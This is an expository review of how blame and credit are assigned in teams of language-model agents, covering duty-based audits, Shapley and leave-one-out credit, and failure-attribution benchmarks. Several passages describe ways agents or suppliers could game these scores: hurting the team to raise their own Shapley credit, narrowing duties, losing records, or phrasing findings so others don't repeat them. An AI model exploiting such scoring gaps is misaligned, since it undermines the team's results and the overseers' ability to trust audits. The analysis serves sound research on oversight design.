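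A further theorem shows how to identify who created a compliant participant's involvement. Before the incident, or openly during the investigation, someone declares a reference policy for each participant, one that follows that participant's duties. Suppose some participants departed from their reference policies, and this raised a compliant colleague's degree of involvement. Reversing all the departures would undo the rise, and because there are finitely many, there is a minimal set whose reversal is enough. That set is a certificate that identifies these departures and the participants responsible, and anyone can check it by replaying the incident with and without them. The formula that graded the colleague's involvement also grades each participant's part in creating it.

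The certificate proves that the departures made a difference, but not that anyone intended to frame the colleague, since an honest malfunction could appear in it too. Du and Chen limit the consequences by recording a departure that broke no duty only as involvement. Different reference policies can also produce different certificates, so whoever declares the policies has some influence over the result.

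When part of the record is missing, Audita also gives a range for each participant's involvement, whereas under a Blackstone-consistent rule greater uncertainty can only lower an agent's score. Suppose two commands were each enough to cause an accident, and the record of one later disappears. The participant that issued the other command gets a range from 1/2 to 1, and the remaining evidence proves the lower end. If a participant's own messages disappear, the lower end of its range may fall, but the upper end stays at least as high as the original finding, and the verdict states whose messages are missing. An operator that based penalties on the lower end alone would still reward a participant for losing its records, unless it also penalised the loss.

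These guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- The auditor can run the system again exactly, with the same models, software and random seeds.
- Participants influence one another only through recorded messages.
- Nobody steals a signing key, though the owners of the keys may be malicious.

The methods for estimating policies could not establish what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Under the first assumption, the auditor can put the agent in that situation and observe what it does. But the auditor can't rerun a human supervisor. If an outside company hosts a model whose output varies between runs, the auditor can only repeat the test and estimate the change in risk.

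The second assumption may be the hardest to meet in a physical workplace, where one robot can influence another by leaving a crate in its path. Du and Chen say that no audit based on the record can detect such influence, and that a participant is fully exonerated only if no such influence occurred.

They also state that a participant cannot change its grade by spreading its output over more messages. This does not cover a supplier that splits its output among several participants registered with separate keys.

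### Blame for outcomes and blame for breaches

A standard of this kind inevitably clears some agents whose errors caused harm. A standard is sound if it passes all conduct that a duty-following agent could produce, and complete if it flags every wrong output that caused the harm. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can be both if duty-following agents sometimes make honest mistakes. Suppose a worker receives a sales file with a mistyped figure. It adds the column correctly, as its duty requires, but reports a wrong total that misleads the manager. A sound standard has to pass the worker, so it cannot also be complete, because it leaves a harmful wrong output unflagged.

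A more detailed set of duties can't close the gap either without doing the worker's job. For any question and any proposed answer, one can construct a record in which an agent reasons consistently to that answer. A sound and complete standard would flag the record exactly when the answer is wrong, so it would amount to a method for checking the answer from the record alone. An auditor that already knows the right answer doesn't face this limit, but it relies on evidence from outside the record.

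Blame for inefficiency does rely on such evidence, because the evaluator has to know the reward for every action in every state. The evaluator can therefore blame an agent for an honest mistake.

In the 2021 paper's example, a driver who ran a stop sign collided with one who kept to the speed limit. Suppose the collision is a loss of 10, the second driver would have prevented it nine times out of ten by speeding, and the first could have done nothing to prevent it. Correcting the second driver reduces the expected loss by 9, and correcting the first doesn't reduce it, whether or not the other driver is also corrected. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and the marginal contribution rule therefore all give the law-abiding driver a blame of 9 and the driver who ran the stop sign a blame of zero.

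Under a verdict based on breach, neither driver would be culpable. The first broke a duty, but this made no difference to the collision. The second may have contributed to the collision but broke no duty. The whole loss therefore goes unassigned.

Which verdict is more useful depends on its purpose. The designer of a self-driving car would want to know that speeding briefly could have prevented the collision, and the outcome-based score shows this. In the formal setting, the agent sees the complete state, so its best policy is to speed only when that is worth the risk. A real driver may not have been able to tell whether speeding was worth the risk, and the driver's score would then include blame for lacking information that every agent has in the formal setting.

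The outcome-based score has a more serious weakness when it is used to set penalties. If the second driver is penalized, drivers learn that obeying the law doesn't protect them, and anyone who can make a law-abiding driver's choices decisive can get that driver penalized. A breach-based verdict removes that danger and lets agents know in advance what they have to do to avoid a penalty. But it gives them no reason to do more than their duty. A checker whose only duty is to confirm the arithmetic can ignore the date on the file without penalty, even if checking it would take no time and save the report.

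A supplier that helps to write the duties can also lower its agent's future breach-based blame by keeping them few and narrow. In a team with several suppliers, each may leave the date check to the others, so that no agent has a duty to do it and none is in breach when all of them omit it. Du and Chen found that changing the standard of duty, with the causal facts held fixed, reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that every verdict must be reported with the standard used. An operator can use outcome-based scores to find gaps in the duties. If a compliant agent repeatedly gets a high blame score, the operator can give it a new duty before the next failure instead of penalising it for the last one.

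## Do these failures matter for today's teams of language-model agents?

The incentive failures matter directly only when developers use blame scores to train agents, to choose which ones to keep, or to pay them or their suppliers. Agents have no reason to change their policies when an operator uses the scores only to find gaps in their duties, or when a developer uses them only to decide which prompt to rewrite. The developer may still repair the wrong agent if an agent's score rises even though it has improved.

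A developer who uses blame scores to diagnose failures can end up selecting agents by those scores without meaning to. Suppose the developer replaces the agent with the highest Shapley blame each month. After a year, the remaining agents have low scores, but some may score low because their policies would suit a better team than the one they work in.

### Credit as a training reward

Methods for training or paying language-model agents can assign credit instead of blame. Assigning credit involves comparing the actual team with smaller teams without some of the agents, whereas assigning blame for inefficiency involves comparing it with teams in which some agents do better.

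SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, trains a planner and workers that answer questions using search tools. One language model plays all the roles under different prompts. Each role's reward is a weighted sum of three parts: the team's result (1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise), a score for valid tool calls, and a marginal credit. A worker's marginal credit is the team's result minus the result of the same run with that worker masked out.

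The S in SHARP stands for Shapley, and the paper presents this credit as an approximation to the Shapley value. But the Shapley value averages over every group that a worker might join, while SHARP considers only the group of all the other workers. This makes it leave-one-out credit, a form of the difference reward, which can differ greatly from the Shapley value. For example, if two workers independently find the answer and either would have been enough, each gets a leave-one-out credit of 0 and a Shapley credit of 1/2.

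With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, SHARP scored 32.56 on average across four question-answering benchmarks. The best competing team, which rewarded every agent only for the team's result, scored 30.81, and a single trained agent scored 27.89. On one benchmark, MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.0% without marginal credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only and 50.8% with both. After training, about 13% of the workers had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. Masking any one of the remaining 83% made no difference, because either its output was useless or another worker had supplied the same information.

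The planner's credit is instead proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, so the planner gains when its workers are indispensable. Suppose each worker finds the answer with probability 0.8, and the team succeeds if at least one worker does. If the planner asks one worker, the team succeeds 80% of the time and the average worker credit is 0.8. If it asks two, the team succeeds 96% of the time, but each worker earns credit only when the other fails, so the average drops to 0.16. The planner's total reward is therefore higher with one worker whenever the weight on its credit is more than a quarter of the weight on the team's result. This is a calculation from the formula, and the reported accuracy gains suggest that any such effect did not dominate in training.

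### Credit as payment

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prompts self-interested language-model agents to estimate their contributions and negotiate payments, without any training. In the simplest test, one agent must pull a lever and lose 1 so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. The Shapley value gives each agent 4.5, so the agent that leaves owes the other 5.5. Agents that couldn't negotiate always failed to cooperate, and agents with ordinary negotiation succeeded only sometimes. Agents that followed the full procedure cooperated and split the gain roughly according to their contributions.

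In a harder test, four heroes had ten turns to defeat a monster. An attack earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks earned only 0.5, although the team could not win without these actions. Agents using ordinary negotiation preferred to attack. Those using the full procedure shared the job of drawing the monster's attacks and performed better as a team.

As printed, the formula that the agents apply after a task also reduces to leave-one-out credit. It multiplies a single difference, between the team's results with and without the agent, by Shapley weights that add up to 1. In the lever game, this gives each agent a credit of 9 if neither can gain anything alone. The credits total 18, but the agents have only 9 to share, so the actual payments depend on the negotiation.

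*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* proposes using a full Shapley calculation for training, but only for successful runs. It then divides each agent's credit among its messages. When a run fails, the method looks for the first harmful message and trains the model to prefer a better one, while still rewarding later attempts at repair. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

### Removing agents instead of correcting them

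The earlier algebra for blame carries over to credit with one change. Write v(S) for the return when only the members of S take part, each with its actual policy, while a fixed stand-in replaces everyone else. Agent i's Shapley credit is

φᵢ = Σ w_S · (v(S∪i) − v(S)),

where the sum again runs over all groups S without i. Agent i is absent from v(S), so its policy can affect only v(S∪i). An agent that maximises its Shapley credit therefore maximises the average return of all the teams that contain it. The actual team is only one of these and has weight 1/n, the same weight as the agent working alone.

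Leave-one-out credit is v(everyone) − v(everyone except i). Like other difference rewards, it rises by exactly as much as the team's return.

An agent has a reason to prepare for better teammates than it has if it is scored by Shapley blame, and for its teammates being absent if it is scored by Shapley credit. Suppose agent 1 has a teammate that achieves nothing alone. Agent 1 can write either brief notes that the teammate turns into a good report, or a self-contained report that leaves the teammate little to add.

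| Agent 1 writes | Return with the teammate | Return alone | Shapley credit | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brief notes | 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| a self-contained report | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |

The self-contained report lowers the team's value by 1, but it raises agent 1's Shapley credit by 1.5 and cuts the teammate's from 4 to 1.5. The earlier argument that sabotage doesn't benefit the saboteur fails here, because agent 1's choice hurts the actual team but helps the hypothetical team used to calculate credit.

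*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* also claims that duplicated work earns almost no credit. That is true of an agent that copies a colleague's message, because it has nothing to copy without the colleague, but not of agents that do the same work independently, like the two workers who each found the answer.

Leave-one-out credit tracks the team's return only if an agent can't influence the run that leaves it out. SHARP doesn't fully ensure this, because it masks a worker's part of a finished run and keeps the other agents' recorded interactions. If the planner repeated the worker's finding in a later message, the masked run could still succeed and the worker would get no credit. A worker could then gain by presenting its findings in a form that others are less likely to repeat. The 2025 proposal avoids this problem by replaying the run only up to the removed agent's first turn and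 having the remaining agents write new messages from there.

Mixing Shapley credit with a shared reward reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mix in simulated control tasks, with agents that are not language models. It divides half of the team's value equally and the other half by the Shapley value. By the same algebra, the actual team's weight in an agent's objective rises from 1/n to 2/(n + 1). In the report example, agent 1 would get 5.5 for the notes and 6 for the self-contained report, so it would still choose the self-contained report, which is worse for the team.

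Ding and colleagues prove that their division is stable in convex games, meaning that no group of agents would gain by leaving the team. A game is convex if an agent adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group inside it. The report example is convex under either of agent 1's policies, so the guarantee holds there even though agent 1 gains by lowering the team's return.

### When all the agents learn at once

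These results compare two policies of one agent while its teammates stay the same, but in training the teammates usually change too. Suppose two workers each run the same slow check. Either worker would improve the team's return by dropping the check if the other kept it, but if both drop it in the same round, nobody checks. Leave-one-out credit can't prevent this, though it does ensure that the return never falls if the agents improve their credit one at a time. If they all change their policies at once in very small steps, their combined change still follows the slope of the team's return. The agents may still get stuck where none of them can improve the return alone.

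Agents with Shapley credit that improve one at a time also pursue a common goal, but it is not the team's return. It is

P = Σ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! · v(S),

where the sum runs over all non-empty groups. To see this, let only agent i change its policy. Every group that contains i has the same weight in P as in i's Shapley credit, and the other groups' returns don't change, so P and i's credit change by the same amount. The weights in P add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and the actual team's weight is 1/n. Its share of the common goal is therefore smaller than its share of any one agent's objective.

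| Agents | Actual team's share of one agent's objective, Shapley credit | The same, half of the reward shared equally | Actual team's share of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 3% |

A small share does no harm when a policy that helps the full team also helps smaller versions of the team, which is probably often the case. The danger of misaligned incentives is greatest for agents with closely linked roles, such as a checker whose work is worthless without a worker.

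These derivations assume that each agent has its own policy, but in SHARP one model plays every role, so an update based on the planner's credit also changes the workers. The main experiments on SHARP and Shapley-Coop don't show whether Shapley credit leads real language-model teams to worse results. They measure accuracy, success in games and the division of rewards. A test of performance monotonicity would hold the teammates fixed, give one agent a better policy and check whether that agent's score improved.

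### Finding the culprit in a log

Most published scores for failed runs are meant for diagnosis, where accuracy matters more than incentives. The 2025 benchmark Who&When tests how well language models can name the agent and the step that caused a failure. According to Du and Chen, the best methods at the time identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. In 2026 they reran the benchmark's three methods on its 184 logs with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. The methods identified the agent in 41% to 51% of cases and the step in 26% to 34%. A version of Audita that only reads the log did about as well, identifying the agent in 41% of cases and the step in 32%. Stronger models and newer methods may do better.

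Blame is difficult to assign partly because a failure may have no single correct culprit. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs, which took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on 16.2%, two agreed on 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%.

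Some of this disagreement is reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, two experts blame different steps because one thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while the other accepts their decision to start by writing code. However, the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a stricter expert would mark many that the others left out. The figures also concern steps, and two experts who mark different steps may still blame the same agent.

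In and colleagues then asked language models to rank the steps, and compared the rankings with the number of experts who had marked each step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for hand-built teams, while random guesses scored 0.13. For automatically built teams, which produced much shorter logs, it scored 0.79, and random guesses scored 0.31. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by counting reasonable answers as errors. These scores measure something different from the 14.2% for Who&When, so they can't be compared with it directly.

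An evaluator can use a blame rule to divide blame among the agents instead of naming a single culprit, but then needs to know what correcting each group of agents would have achieved. Rerunning the task for every group takes a lot of compute, and a language model may write something different each time.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a way to assign credit without rerunning the team. A language model traces each graded point in the final output back to the messages that support it, and the method then uses the Shapley value to divide the credit for that point. Suppose agent B finds some evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer from B's original. The answer doesn't depend on C's version, so B and E each get half the credit and C gets none.

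On 50 medical questions answered by three agents, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.814 with the exact Shapley rankings, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out credit. The method needed about 14 model calls per question, while the exact calculation took 96. The test suited the method because the agents worked on separate parts of each question and didn't react to one another.

In four more complex workflows, Jiang and colleagues compared each agent's credit with the damage done when they put false information into its output. Under medium and strong corruption, the rankings of agents by credit and by damage had an average correlation of 0.87. But some agents that contributed little content could still ruin the final result, and a developer who checked only the agents with the most credit would miss them.

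### A contest between Shapley and a duty-based audit

Du and Chen compared several methods of assigning responsibility for failures in a live team that solves school mathematics problems. A planner sets up the work, three solvers answer in parallel, an aggregator combines their answers by a declared rule, and a verifier checks the result. Du and Chen introduced faults and reran the team to find out what each fault caused. They measured a method's error by summing the differences between the responsibility it assigned to each agent and the responsibility they considered correct.

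| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the right answer | 0.170 |
| Audita as it could run in practice | 0.159 |

The judge names only one culprit, but in 95% to 98% of the failures the correct answer included both a solver, which made a mistake, and the aggregator, which broke the rule that would have prevented the harm.

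The Shapley value's disadvantage is less certain. Its error had a standard deviation of 0.042 across the three sets of cases, which is large compared with the gap between its error and Audita's. On the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, the Shapley value had an error of 0.041, against 0.111 for Audita with access to the right answer. Audita's error was lower by 0.037 on an 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.053 on the 72-billion-parameter model.

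The standard of correctness also favours Audita, because Du and Chen based it on the same duty-based test of culpability that Audita applies. Without its duties, Audita's error was well above the Shapley value's. The comparison therefore shows only which method best reproduces a duty-based verdict. A different standard, such as how much return each agent could have recovered, could rank the methods differently.

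The effect of the standard is even clearer in Du and Chen's simulated robot accidents, where they calculated the correct responsibility exactly. Audita made no errors. The Shapley value's average error was 0.452, higher than the best language-model judges' 0.303, partly because it assigned responsibility to agents that had broken no duty.

In simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. This weakness doesn't depend on how responsibility is divided. After such an accident, a developer who relied on the judge would repair or replace an agent that didn't need fixing.
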